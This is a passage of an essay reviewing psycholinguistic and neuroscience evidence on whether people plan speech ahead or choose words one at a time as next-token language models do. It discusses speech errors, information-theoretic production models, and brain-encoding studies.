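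One participant also prepared sequences of the real words "clouds", "vanish" and "abruptly" in various orders. Of 128 electrodes, 23 responded differently depending on the first word, four on the second and none on the third. Krasa and colleagues then had the participant prepare the same four syllables as one long word or as two short ones. Information about the last two syllables was weaker when they belonged to a second word. So the unit of planning seems to be the word rather than a fixed number of sounds.

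These areas control the movements of speech, and the researchers suggest that others may hold plans for several words. Damage from the disease may also have shortened the range. The participant had heard the whole sequence and presumably remembered it, so a small scope at this level doesn't show how much of a sentence a speaker has in mind. The result fits what Garrett found in slips and Meyer found in her experiment, which is that people choose words further ahead than they prepare sounds.

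### How writers revise

Language models learn mostly from writing, and writers, unlike speakers, can delete a sentence, insert a reason into the middle of an earlier one or write the introduction last. Researchers study this with keystroke logging. Programs such as Inputlog, developed by Mariëlle Leijten and Luuk Van Waes at the University of Antwerp, record every keypress and cursor movement and when it happened.

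In the logs, the order of words in a finished text often differs from the order in which the writer typed them. Someone might type "The clinic closed in June", finish the paragraph, and then return to add "after losing its grant" and then change "June" to "May". The published sentence is "The clinic closed in May after losing its grant". A model trained on it learns to predict "after" from "May", although the writer typed "after" first.

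Between revisions, people write forwards in bursts of several words separated by pauses. Ann Chenoweth and John Hayes found in 2001 that students wrote longer bursts in their first language than in a foreign one. These bursts are consistent with the view that writers still produce each new fragment from left to right. But then left-to-right generation would explain only drafting, and much of the text that models learn from would be the product of other processes, such as revision.

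Keystroke logs could also help explain why language models predict text better forwards than backwards. Researchers could randomly assign writers to type an essay almost straight through or to rearrange it heavily, then check whether the forward advantage is larger in the first group's essays.

### Could a next-token model behave like this?

An autoregressive model with no information about later words could not reproduce these findings. But real models sometimes have such information, so it is more interesting to compare a speaker who has a message in mind with a model that plans internally while writing one token at a time.

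Such a model could probably produce anticipations, since a planned word might come out early if the activity for it became too strong. Something like this happened in Jacopin's experiment, where the inserted word usually started the new line instead of ending it. But Jacopin had inserted the word, so this was not a slip in a plan the model had made itself.

A model could also select a verb before an object. To meet Hanna and Ameisen's criteria for planning, a model writing Japanese would need an active representation of the verb before the object appears, and suppressing that representation would have to change the choice of object. A model that met both criteria would match the results of Momma and colleagues while still writing left to right.

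The effect of the deadline is harder to match. An ordinary model does a fixed amount of computation per token and can't delay its answer to do more, whereas the people in Ferreira and Swets's first experiment waited more than two seconds before speaking. Developers can let a model do more computation by having it write hidden notes or filler tokens before its answer. Researchers could vary the number of filler tokens before "The answer is forty-seven" and check when the sum becomes readable in the model's internal activity. If the model behaved like people, it would work out part of the sum while writing "The answer is" when given few fillers, and the whole sum before writing "The" when given many. However, the experimenter would set the model's delay, whereas people choose how long to wait.

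Exchanges, such as saying "that log could use another fire" for "that fire could use another log", are the best test. A model that wrote "that log could use another" by mistake would then have "log" in its input, and because it was trained on mostly correct text, it would tend to continue sensibly. It would be unlikely to write "fire" unless it had kept the unused word and a place for it in a form that its output did not overwrite. Such a stored word and place would be close to what psychologists mean by a message and a grammatical frame.

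Researchers could test this by adding random noise to the internal activity of a model that describes pictures and collecting its errors. The picture would give the model something to say before it has any text to continue. If the model swapped nouns with nouns across phrases, as people do, slips of the tongue would no longer favour the traditional theory over an autoregressive one with planning. If it instead continued sensibly from the wrong word, such swaps in human speech would remain evidence that people fill the slots of a sentence differently.

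## Theories in which speakers predict their next word

Long before ChatGPT, psychologists built neural networks that learn language by predicting the next word and then produce sentences one word at a time. Their theories are the best-developed versions of the idea that people produce language as language models do, and researchers have compared them with what speakers say. In nearly all of them, though, each word depends on what the speaker means as well as on the preceding words.

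### What a message adds

A language model with nothing but text to go on computes

p(next word | previous words)

while a speaker with a message in mind would use

p(next word | previous words, message)

Suppose the customers of a café all begin their orders with "I'd like a glass of". Half of them want water, 40 per cent want juice and 10 per cent want milk, and they all name the drink they want. A model trained on transcripts of these orders will give the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and nobody could predict the next word better without knowing what the customer wants. But if customers chose their own words by drawing from those probabilities, on average only 42 per cent of them would order the drink they wanted (0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.42).

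The transcripts would look the same either way, with "water" in half of the orders. The two formulas are linked by an identity:

p(next word | previous words) = the sum, over all messages, of p(message | previous words) × p(next word | previous words, message)

For "water" this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.5. The probabilities a language model learns are therefore averages over what different speakers meant. The model can predict people's words well even if every speaker chooses words to fit a message.

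We can't infer the order in which a speaker chooses her words from the fact that she has a message, because the chain rule also holds when every probability depends on that message. If Barenholtz counted the message as part of the context, his theory would resemble the ones below, but language would no longer depend only on its own internal statistics.

### A network that learns to speak by predicting

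*Becoming syntactic* (Chang, Dell and Bock, 2006) uses the dual-path model, a network in which two pathways jointly determine each word. The sequencing pathway is a small recurrent network that takes in the latest word and a memory of the earlier ones, and learns what kinds of words tend to follow. The other pathway carries the message. It has one set of units for concepts, such as BIRD and HURT, and another for roles, such as the action, its cause and whoever it affects.

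To produce the sentence "Mary was hurt by the bird", the program first sets up the message by making strong temporary connections from the action role to HURT, from the affected role to MARY and from the cause role to BIRD. Other units indicate which roles the event has and how prominent each one is. Here MARY is more prominent than BIRD, which favours a passive sentence.

The network then produces the sentence one word at a time. The sequencing pathway activates the affected role, the temporary connection from that role activates MARY, and MARY activates the word "Mary". The network feeds this word back in as input and computes the next one. Words like "was" and "by" come mainly from the sequencing pathway, which has learned where they belong. The network never stores a finished sentence, but the whole message is available throughout.

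During training, the network predicts each word of a sentence, compares its prediction with the actual word and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. Language models learn from the same kind of error. Some training sentences come with a message, as when a child hears "the dog is sleeping" while watching the dog, and others come without one. Because the sequencing pathway works with roles rather than particular things, the network can put a familiar noun in a role that noun has never had before.

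The model's main success is in explaining structural priming. People who have just heard or said a passive sentence are more likely to use a passive for an unrelated event. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the effect persists across ten intervening sentences, which is hard to explain if the structure just stays active in the mind for a while. Chang and colleagues proposed that priming is a by-product of learning that continues into adulthood. An unexpected passive causes a prediction error, and the resulting adjustment makes passives slightly more likely in future.

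To test this, Chang and colleagues gave the model a prime such as "the beer is smashed by Marty", without a message, and let it learn from the sentence as usual. They then gave it a message about a boy hurting a sister, which it could express in the active or the passive. They made the two participants almost equally prominent (0.5 and 0.475), so that a small change in the connections could change which structure the model chose. The model accounted for most of what psychologists then knew about structural priming in adults, as well as key findings about how children acquire syntax.

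Barenholtz has cited priming without explicit memory as evidence for his theory, and the dual-path model supports part of it, in that people may well learn sentence structure by predicting words. But in the model, priming shifts the choice between two ways of expressing a message the speaker already has. The evidence on what prediction-based theories imply about development is mixed, according to *A Comprehensive Examination of Prediction-Based Error as a Mechanism for Syntactic Development*, which includes a study of 140 children aged three to nine.

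In 2014, Dell and Chang built a broader proposal, the P-chain, around the model. They argued that listeners use their production system to predict upcoming words, that wrong predictions cause learning, and that this learning shows up as priming in adults and language acquisition in children. The learning changes the production system, which then produces the person's own speech.

If they are right, Barenholtz is partly justified in using findings about readers as evidence about speakers. However, comprehension and production overlap only partly, because a listener has to work out the message from the words, while a speaker already has a message and needs to find words for it.

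The dual-path model is tiny by today's standards, with 40 units in its main hidden layer. It learns an artificial language with messages that the researchers supply, so it doesn't explain where a speaker's messages come from. Fitz and Chang (2009) extended it to sentences with several clauses, and suggested that it might help explain how people learn complex yes/no questions without direct experience of them.

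### Serving a goal at limited mental cost

Prediction has a different role in Futrell's *Information-theoretic principles in incremental language production* (2023). He treats speaking as a series of actions, each of which should serve the speaker's goal without taking too much mental effort. The most predictable word is the easiest to say, and it takes more effort to say a different word when the goal requires it.

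Futrell, in *An information-theoretic account of availability effects in language production*, gives the formula. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of the next word is proportional to

exp[ln p₀(word | words so far) + α × reward + γ × future value]

The first term, p₀, is what the speaker would tend to say regardless of her goal, and Futrell notes that it is a language model in the technical sense. The reward is how much information the word gives a listener about what she means. The number α sets how strongly the goal influences her choice, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight she gives to the rest of the utterance.

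Here is an invented example in which a speaker has seen an oak and has said "I saw the". The rewards are 1 for "tree", 3 for "oak" and −3 for "cat", and for simplicity γ is 0:

| Next word | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tree | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| oak | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| cat | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

When α is 0, the speaker is a pure language model and says "cat" almost a third of the time. At 0.5 she usually says "tree", which is true but vague. She reliably says "oak" only when the goal has a strong influence. Barenholtz's strong claim, taken literally, is the special case of Futrell's theory in which the goal has no influence. Futrell obtains p₀ by averaging over all the goals a speaker might have, as in the café, so the language model in his theory is a product of goal-directed speech.

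The other number, γ, sets how much weight a speaker gives to later effort, from 0 (greedy choice) to 1 (full planning). Suppose one way of continuing a sentence takes 1 unit of effort now and 5 later, while another takes 2 now and 1 later. The second takes less effort overall, 3 units instead of 6. But a speaker who multiplies later effort by γ compares 1 + 5γ with 2 + γ, so she will choose the first whenever γ is below 0.25. She may therefore make the rest of her sentence harder to produce, even when she knows what she wants to say.

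Futrell tested the theory on the optional "that" in sentences like "This is the book (that) everyone likes". In his simulations, speakers said "that" more often when the following clause was hard to predict, because it postponed a word that took more effort to produce. The effect disappeared as γ approached 1, so it depends on speakers giving less weight to later effort than to present effort. He found the expected pattern in 2,904 relative clauses that Roger Levy and Florian Jaeger had collected for an earlier study. Each extra unit of surprisal on the clause's first word multiplied the odds of "that" by about 1.3.

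Levy and Jaeger had explained the pattern differently. On their theory, uniform information density, speakers spread information evenly over an utterance, so they add "that" to make an unexpected clause less surprising. Researchers can test the explanations against each other in Mandarin, which requires a classifier between a number and a noun. To say "one computer", a speaker can use *tái*, which applies to machines, or *gè*, which goes with almost anything. A specific classifier makes a rare noun less surprising, so if speakers spread information evenly, they should use specific classifiers more often before rare nouns.

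In Zhan and Levy's picture-naming experiment, speakers preferred the generic classifier before rare nouns and used it more when they were in a hurry. Futrell's model reproduced both results in a simulated language of 200 nouns and ten specific classifiers, with a lower α representing time pressure.

A speaker who says *tái* must already know that she is about to name a machine, much as a language model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an". If she says *gè* instead, she may know exactly which object she means but still be looking for its name. Both cases fit a speaker who knows what she wants to say before she has the words, though the experiment guaranteed this by showing her a picture.

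Futrell agrees with Barenholtz that people make up much of an utterance as they go. UC Irvine's *Rethinking Language Production using Information Theory* (2023), a summary of his theory, states that speakers "do not start with a full plan for an utterance". But in his theory, speakers have a communicative goal before they start speaking. The theory is at Marr's computational level, so a brain's behavior could fit the formula without the brain calculating any of the quantities in it.

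More recent models keep the goal but differ in how far ahead the speaker looks. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) treats each point in an utterance as a choice among possible continuations. It samples them from a language model adjusted to take the speaker's goal into account, and finds that speakers favour the less surprising ones. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) instead has the speaker compare whole utterances and pick the one with the lowest value of

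surprisal of the message given the utterance + surprisal of the utterance

The first part is the risk that the listener will miss the point, and the second is larger for wording that is unusual for that listener, such as "flat" for an American. In an invented example, "apartment" has a probability of 0.02 and conveys the right meaning with probability 0.9, while "flat" has probabilities of 0.005 and 0.6. The two parts add up to 4.0 nats for "apartment" and 5.8 for "flat", so the speaker says "apartment".

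Choosing word by word and choosing among whole utterances can give different results, even when the speaker's goal is the same. In an example from *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018), speakers have to pick out an object. The speaker who compares whole utterances prefers "red dress" for one of the objects, while the word-by-word speaker gives the same utterances substantially different probabilities. Researchers could therefore test how far ahead people look by giving them goals for which the best first word leads to a poor ending.

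### Speaking in chunks

Some psychologists think the main constraint on language is how quickly people forget what they have just heard. Christiansen and Chater (2015), in *The Now-or-Never bottleneck*, argue that new material rapidly wipes out the old, so listeners have to compress speech as it arrives, turning sounds into words, words into phrases and phrases into larger units before they lose them. Listeners also have to use prediction to interpret each part correctly the first time, because they can't go back to the original sounds. On this theory, children learn language by learning to process it, rather than by working out a grammar.

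The same limit means that speakers should not prepare too much too soon. A word chosen early takes up memory until it is spoken, so speakers should choose words shortly before they need them and in roughly the order they will say them. This agrees with Barenholtz about the order of choice. But the theory also requires the language system to represent an utterance at several levels at once, and a speaker who works from a message to phrases and then to words is not choosing each word from the preceding words alone.

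Christiansen has since questioned how much grammar these levels need. In "Evidence for the representation of non-hierarchical structures in language" (January 2026), Yngwie Nielsen and Christiansen studied word sequences that cut across grammatical phrases. In "She ate the cake", "the cake" is a phrase, and it combines with "ate" to form a larger one. "Can I have a" and "in the middle of the" are not grammatical phrases, but sequences like them are among the most common in English.

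SciTechDaily's *Have We Been Wrong About Language for 70 Years* (2026) reports that Nielsen and Christiansen used experiments, an eye-tracking study and an analysis of phone conversations. People processed a sequence of word classes faster if they had recently encountered the same sequence, even when it wasn't a phrase. Nielsen concludes that traditional grammar cannot capture everything people mentally represent about the structure of language. Christiansen suggests that flatter structures might even account for language use in general.

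The finding makes sense if people learn which kinds of words follow which, as a language model does, but it doesn't rule out that they also have hierarchical structures. In *Hierarchy in language interpretation*, Coopmans, De Hoop and colleagues (2022) found evidence of hierarchy by asking people to interpret phrases like "second blue ball". In a row of balls coloured green, blue, red and blue, the phrase could mean the blue ball in second place or the second of the blue balls, in fourth place. People favoured the second of the blue balls, which treats "blue ball" as a unit that "second" modifies. A neural network could do the same, but whether it did depended on its training examples.

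Chunks also fit awkwardly with word-by-word production. If a speaker retrieves "in the middle of the" as one item, she has "middle" ready before she says "in". Barenholtz could treat the whole chunk as a single token, but then his theory would explain very little about the order in which people choose words.

### Predictable words are shorter

People pronounce predictable words more quickly and less distinctly. In "a glass of water", "of" may shrink to little more than a vowel. This could be because speakers find their words by predicting them, since an expected word should be easier to retrieve. But words are also shorter when they are predictable from the words that come after them, which might show that the speaker has already planned those later words.

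Upadhye and Futrell (*Back to the Future*, 2025) tried to separate the influence of earlier and later words. They measured the durations of 435,795 words from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, leaving out utterances in which speakers corrected themselves. To estimate the probabilities, they trained a small GPT-2 model on a different collection of conversations. They moved one word to the end of each training example so that the model, which works from left to right, would learn to predict that word from the words on both sides of it. For example, they moved "first" to the end of "So this is the first time I did this conversation", after "So this is the" and "time I did this conversation".

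They also introduced a new measure of how much the later words add to what the earlier ones already reveal:

ln [p(word | earlier and later words) / p(word | earlier words)]

Consider "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail". If "send" has a probability of 0.01 given the words before it and 0.40 given the words on both sides, the measure is ln 40, or 3.7 nats. After "I went to the post office to", the same word might already have a probability of 0.5, rising to 0.8 once we see the rest. The measure is then only 0.5 nats, since the later words add little. (All four probabilities are invented.)

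After allowing for a word's frequency and length, the speed of the speech, and the speaker's age and sex, each unit of log predictability from earlier words shortened a word by 2 or 3 milliseconds, and each unit from later words shortened it by 33 to 38 milliseconds, depending on the measure. The measures have different scales, so the sizes of these effects can't be compared directly, but adding predictability from later words considerably improved the predictions of word duration.

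An influential 2009 study by Alan Bell and colleagues found that the durations of content words depended on the following word but not the preceding one, while those of the most common function words depended only on the preceding one. Upadhye and Futrell instead found that the durations of content words depended on the context on both sides, and that all the effects were weaker for function words. They used a neural network and longer contexts, whereas Bell and colleagues had counted pairs of neighbouring words.

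The backward effect seems to show that speakers plan ahead, though it could have other causes. A speaker who knew nothing about what would follow "send" couldn't shorten it in preparation for the rest of the sentence, and some researchers think speakers hurry through a word when the next one is ready.

One possible explanation for the backward effect is that later words supply context the speaker already had from the conversation. Upadhye and Futrell's measures use only words from the same sentence. If two people had been talking about parcels for five minutes, "send" would come easily to a speaker who relied on everything said so far. The researchers' model would not have that conversation as input, so "through the mail" would add information about the topic. The kind of speaker Barenholtz describes, with a long memory and no plan, could therefore produce a backward effect. Researchers could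 check by including the preceding conversation in the measure and seeing how much of the effect remains.

The later words also reveal the speaker's message. Someone who intends to talk about posting alligators may find "send" quickly, before she has chosen "through" or "mail", because it fits what she means. Upadhye and Futrell describe past and future words as observable approximations of the message. On this reading, the effect is evidence that speakers know what they want to say, but not that they have prepared the wording.

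The new measure can't settle the question because it is symmetrical. "Send" makes "through the mail" more likely by the same factor as "through the mail" makes "send" more likely, so the measure can't show whether the speaker chose the verb to suit the ending or the ending to suit the verb. Other recent work suggests that neighbouring words may be enough to explain the shortening, in which case speakers might need to look only a word ahead. The backward effect is therefore modest evidence for a message or a plan, with a likelihood ratio above 1 but not far above it.

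Upadhye and Futrell's other study examined 773 slips that speakers had corrected themselves, such as "you simply have to take accumulate your sick leave" and "if people start becoming having chronic illness". The correction gives a good idea of what the speaker had meant to say. For each slip, the researchers compared the wrong word with the other words in a 14,116-word vocabulary to find out what made the speaker more likely to say it.

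The wrong words tended to be common, similar in meaning and sound to the intended word, and predictable from the words before them. This pattern is some of the best evidence that speakers have something like a language model. For example, one speaker wanted to say "accumulate" after "you simply have to" but said "take", which is an easy word to say there. In Futrell's theory, slips like this happen when the automatic tendency outweighs the speaker's goal.

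By contrast, the more predictable a word was from later words, the less likely it was to appear as an error. Upadhye and Futrell suggest that speakers use upcoming material to keep out unsuitable words, and that errors occur when they don't use it enough.

However, part of this result may come from how the comparison works. The speaker said "your sick leave" after correcting herself, so those words would suit "accumulate" better than "take", even if she hadn't thought of them until then. Since the analysis always counts the corrected word as a non-error, a good fit with the later words would tend to look like protection against errors.

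The corrections themselves are harder for a pure next-word theory to explain. "You simply have to take your sick leave" is a good sentence, so the speaker could not have noticed a mistake from the words so far. She must have compared "take" with something else, presumably what she meant.

### When the verb agrees with the wrong noun

Barenholtz counts agreement attraction, as in "The key to the cabinets are missing", among the errors that increase with distance. The speaker does seem to have lost track of the subject and made the verb agree with the most recent noun. A speaker guided only by what she meant to say would know that a single key was missing.

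Rathi, Futrell and Jurafsky, in *Soft production preferences emerge from a bottleneck on memory*, show how limited memory could cause such errors. Their measure of memory load, predictive information, adds up the extra uncertainty at each context length compared with having the whole context. Suppose the uncertainty about the next word is 8 bits with no context, 5 bits with one word, and 4 bits with two or more. The predictive information is (8 − 4) + (5 − 4) = 5 bits. To represent fading memory, they multiply each successive term by a number between 0 and 1. With a multiplier of 0.5, the total in this example is 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 bits.

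Rathi and colleagues calculated this penalty for sentences in a small artificial language, with and without attraction errors. The sentences with errors had the lower penalty when distant words counted for little, but the correct sentences did when distant words counted almost fully. The simulation also reproduced the well-known finding that plural nouns attract verbs more strongly than singular ones. Three quarters of the nouns in the artificial language were singular, roughly as in English, and they attribute the stronger attraction to the rarity of plurals.

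This explanation depends on forgetting, not on next-word prediction itself. A language model that can still access the whole sentence has less reason to make the mistake, and GPT-2 chose the correct verb more reliably than people do. A speaker who starts with a message could make the same error if she worked out the verb's form from a fading memory of the subject. Attraction is therefore evidence that people have limited memory for what they have just said, which both theories can accommodate.

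Distance in words is also a poor predictor of when the errors happen. In 1992, Kathryn Bock and Cooper Cutting found more errors after phrases like "the editor of the history books" than after "the editor who rejected the books", although the plural noun comes right before the verb in both. A noun inside a separate clause apparently interferes less. In 2002, Julie Franck, Gabriella Vigliocco and Janet Nicol compared phrases with three nouns, such as "the computer with the programs for the experiment" and "the computer with the program for the experiments". The plural in the middle caused more errors than the one next to the verb, although it is further from the verb in words. It is closer to the subject in the grammatical structure. If speakers just forgot more with each word, the last noun should have caused the most errors.

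Vigliocco and Nicol had already controlled for distance in 1998 by having people ask questions. In "Are the helicopter for the flights safe?", the speaker gets the verb wrong before saying either noun, yet people made this kind of error about as often in questions as in statements. The error can't have come from words they had already spoken, because "flights", the plural noun that led to it, comes after the verb. But people had seen the phrase "the helicopter for the flights" beforehand, so it was already in memory, and the result doesn't show how far ahead people plan when they compose a sentence themselves.

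## What brain recordings share with language models

Barenholtz also cites studies in which researchers used the internal representations of language models to predict some of a person's brain activity while they listened or spoke, even before the word in question had begun. We need to know how this method works to judge whether the results mean that the brain predicts words as a model does.

### How an encoding model works

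A language model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers. An encoding model is a regression, a formula fitted to data, that estimates brain activity from those numbers. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the vector for "monkey" is (0.9, 0.2). If the best weights for one electrode are 3 and −1, the formula predicts an activity of 3 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 = 2.5 units when a listener hears "monkey".

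Researchers choose the weights using some of the words and test the formula on the rest. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, where 0 means the vectors don't help and 1 means they predict the activity perfectly. Researchers fit a separate formula for each electrode and each moment before or after the word begins, so they can see when brain activity contains information about the word. A good score 300 milliseconds before a word starts needs an explanation, unlike one 300 milliseconds after, when the listener has already heard some of the word.

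### Activity before a listener hears a word

For *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) recorded neural activity from electrodes on the brains of nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. They then predicted this activity from static word vectors, which are the same in every context. The predictions were most accurate 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, but they were above chance up to 800 milliseconds before it.

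The early activity also seemed to follow what a listener would expect. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, the patients' brain activity matched the predicted word before they heard the actual word, and matched the actual word afterwards.

Another 50 people read the transcript and guessed each of its 5,113 words from the preceding ones. They were right 28 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for always guessing "the". The share of people who guessed a word correctly correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 gave it. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the brain, like an autoregressive model, continuously predicts the next word, though they added that the two process words by different internal mechanisms.

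The guesses are good evidence that people can predict words when asked. The brain recordings were meant to show that listeners also predict words without being asked to.

### The same signs in systems that cannot predict

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues offer a simpler explanation in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (2026). Neighbouring words are related. Someone who hears "Holmes" has often just heard "Sherlock", so a regression can use the vector for "Holmes" to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock". That response occurs before "Holmes" begins, whether or not the listener expects "Holmes".

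Suppose each word's vector is a single number, and the numbers of neighbouring words have a correlation of 0.3. Suppose also that brain activity during a word has a correlation of 0.5 with that word's number and is otherwise random. Activity during one word will then have a correlation of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 with the next word's number. If the next word is very predictable, so that the two words' numbers have a correlation of 0.6, this rises to 0.30. A brain that responded only to the current word would therefore show both supposed signs of prediction, which are correlations above zero before a word begins and higher correlations for predictable words.

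Schönmann and colleagues first found both hallmarks in magnetic recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. They then replaced the brain activity with data that could not contain predictions, using static vectors of the words being spoken at each moment in one test and acoustic measurements of the speech in another. Both hallmarks appeared in both tests. A second set of recordings, from 27 people, used computer-generated speech that researchers had altered to reduce acoustic confounds. In these recordings, predictable words had no advantage in the sound and no reliable advantage in the brain activity.

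Goldstein and colleagues had tried to rule out this explanation by removing from each vector the information it shared with the previous word's vector. Schönmann and colleagues found that the corrected vectors no longer predicted the previous word's vector but still predicted how that word sounded. A corrected vector for "Holmes" still identifies the word, so the regression can learn which sounds usually come before it. Leaving out repeated word pairs, another of the original checks, did not prevent this either. The results were the same for the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used.

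The same explanation might cover the finding about GPT-2's wrong predictions. GPT-2 predicts a word that fits the preceding words, so that word's vector should usually be a better guide to the brain's response to the preceding words than an unexpected word's vector.

One of the paper's reviewers asked whether prediction is just picking up relations between words. Schönmann and colleagues replied that a recording of speech also contains those relations but does not anticipate anything. Another reviewer pointed out that the brain might also be predicting words. Schönmann and colleagues agreed that this was an open question and proposed a stricter test, in which brain activity counts as evidence of prediction only if it gives higher early scores than the sound does. Their own brain recordings did not pass, but magnetic recordings are noisy, so they could fail the test even if the brain does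 predict words.

In a *Language Models* commentary on the study, Antonello (2026) notes that encoding results are correlations and calls for experiments that test causes directly.

In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026) tested the more specific idea that a listener who expects a word activates its representation early. They reanalysed the podcast and Sherlock Holmes recordings. The early scores remained even after they removed the influence of the eight preceding words from each vector, but the experiment with sound suggests that no such correction is enough.

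Azizpour and colleagues then trained an encoding model on activity from one moment and tested it on activity from another. If listeners activate a word's representation early, a model trained on activity 300 milliseconds after the word begins should also work on activity from before the word. The model worked only in a short period just before the word, which could account for at most 400 milliseconds of the early effect. Adding the vectors of past words improved the scores, but adding those of future words did not. They conclude that the early activity is not an early version of the response to the word. The evidence was judged incomplete in the journal's assessment, partly because the brain might represent an expected word differently from one it is hearing.

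*Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* also connects the early scores to what listeners have just heard. This 2026 study used Whisper, a speech transcription model, and found that the early peak disappeared when the researchers removed the 200 milliseconds of audio before each word from the model's input. They think the peak reflects real continuity in speech, where earlier sounds help to predict later words. That explanation is compatible with the brain predicting words, but it doesn't show that the brain was doing so.

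Other researchers have measured the strength of brain activity rather than which word it matches. Neuroscience News' *Human Brains and AI Share Predictive Language Processing Principles* describes a 2026 study by Nikola Kölbl and colleagues, in which 29 people listened to an audiobook. The researchers found more anticipatory activity before predictable nouns and a weaker response after them. The weaker response fits many earlier findings. The earlier activity is harder to interpret, because predictable nouns tend to follow different words from unpredictable ones, and listeners may have been responding to those words. Achim Schilling, one of the researchers, cautions that similar results don't necessarily mean that brains and models work the same way.

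### What happens before a speaker says a word

A speaker has to prepare a word before saying it, so we would expect the brain to have some information about the word beforehand. Goldstein and colleagues examined the timing of this information in *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space* (2025). They recorded about 100 hours of conversation between four epilepsy patients and their visitors and hospital staff. The patients heard about 290,000 words and spoke about 230,000.

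The researchers used two kinds of vectors from Whisper, one representing the sound of speech and the other representing words in context, and tested their encoding models on conversations not used for fitting. When patients spoke, the models using word vectors predicted brain activity most accurately in a frontal language area, about 500 milliseconds before a word began. Accuracy for the sound vectors peaked about 200 milliseconds before the word, in areas for movement and sensation. When the patients listened, the order was reversed. Accuracy for the sound vectors peaked in a hearing area about 50 milliseconds after a word began, and accuracy for the word vectors peaked in the frontal area about 250 milliseconds after.

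The researchers also divided each word's sound into 20-millisecond segments. The scores for all the segments peaked at about the same time, roughly 300 milliseconds before the word, which suggests that speakers prepare the sounds of a word together. After the word began, the peaks came one after another, as they do in listeners, presumably because the speakers were hearing themselves.

The criticism of the listening studies also applies to recordings of people speaking, but less strongly. Neighbouring words are just as closely related when people speak, so some of the early score may come from previous words, especially because Whisper's word vectors include context. But an echo of the previous word should be weaker than the response to the word itself (0.15 compared with 0.5 in the example above), and in speakers the highest scores came before the word. The same kinds of vectors gave later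 peaks when the same patients listened, so the vectors alone cannot explain the early peaks. The criticism therefore makes it less certain exactly how early the information appears, but not whether speakers prepare words before saying them. Every theory of speaking predicts that they do, so the finding has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

A second analysis of these conversations, *Information-making processes in the speaker's brain drive human conversations* (Goldstein, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is more useful for comparing theories. It used GPT-2 and Llama 2 to separate the most predictable 30 per cent of words from the least predictable 30 per cent. Llama 2's top prediction was correct for about a quarter of all words, but its top 167 predictions were needed to include the correct word 90 per cent of the time.

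Before a word began, listeners' brain activity gave higher scores for predictable words, as in the podcast study. Speakers' activity gave higher scores for unpredictable words. Of 123 electrodes, 110 showed this pattern and four the opposite. Speakers also paused 100 to 150 milliseconds longer before unpredictable words. Both effects remained when the researchers compared the same words in predictable and unpredictable contexts, so word rarity did not explain them.

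Relations between neighbouring words cannot easily explain the speakers' result, because those relations should raise the scores of predictable words. The pauses might explain it, though. After a longer silence, the recording contains less activity from the previous word and the speaker has had more time to prepare the next one, so the next word may be easier to detect. Comparing predictable and unpredictable words that follow equally long pauses could test this.

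*Information-making processes in the speaker's brain drive human conversations forward* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that speakers produce informative words through processes that language models lack. It also suggested that speakers aim to defy their listeners' expectations. A simpler explanation is that speakers have something to say. A café customer who wants milk will ask for it even if most people order water, without trying to surprise anyone.

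The pauses fit Futrell's theory that speakers need extra effort to say an unlikely word when their goal requires that word. A program that draws words from a model's probabilities takes no longer to pick an unlikely word than a likely one. But Barenholtz could reply that a brain might take longer to retrieve a word that the preceding words have only weakly activated. The pauses are therefore modest evidence that speakers start with a message, and they don't show how much of the wording they have planned.

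*The Road Not Taken* (2025) examines words that people could have said but didn't, and its recordings come closest to next-word generation. A language model ranked the likely next words at each point in a conversation. Activity in language areas before a word matched the vectors of both the word that followed and several highly ranked candidates. Averaging the top candidates' vectors gave a better match than any single candidate, and including more candidates in the average improved the match further. The pattern appeared in both speakers and listeners, and encoding models trained on one worked on the other.

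If speakers choose each word from probabilities, we would expect them to activate a range of likely next words. But the criticism by Schönmann and colleagues seems to apply strongly to the evidence that they do. The model predicts the candidates from the preceding words, so their average vector partly summarizes those words. Brain activity that represented only what the person had just said could match that average, and might match it better as the number of candidates grew. The researchers also used arbitrary vectors without information about meaning, but this doesn't solve the problem.

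Traditional theories of speaking also allow several words to compete, such as "sofa" and "couch" for the same piece of furniture. In these theories the candidates come from the message the speaker wants to express, whereas a next-word mechanism would draw them from the preceding words. Researchers could test this by showing a speaker a picture of milk after the words "a glass of". If the speaker uses only the preceding words, the picture should not change how strongly "water" and "juice" are activated. If the speaker starts with a message, "milk" should be activated more strongly than either.

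### Shared representations without a shared procedure

Brains and language models are most alike in how they represent words. In *Linguistic coupling between neural systems for speech production and comprehension*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2026) scanned 30 pairs of people as they talked to each other. They compared two encoding models, one that used the same weights for speaking and listening and one that could use different weights for each. The shared weights accounted for about 80 per cent of the encoding performance. The overlap between speaking and listening was smallest in brain areas that process sounds and control speech movements.

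This gives some support to Barenholtz's use of evidence about comprehension to study production, because the same brain areas seem to respond to similar features of words in both. But the overlap is incomplete. Encoding models trained on people listening to a story also worked for conversation, but training on conversation improved average scores by 41 per cent for listening and 49 per cent for speaking. The scans were also too slow to show the order in which speakers chose their words. Electrode recordings can show timing, and in an earlier study of five pairs of patients, Zada and colleagues (2024) found information about a word in the speaker's brain before the speaker said it and in the listener's brain afterwards.

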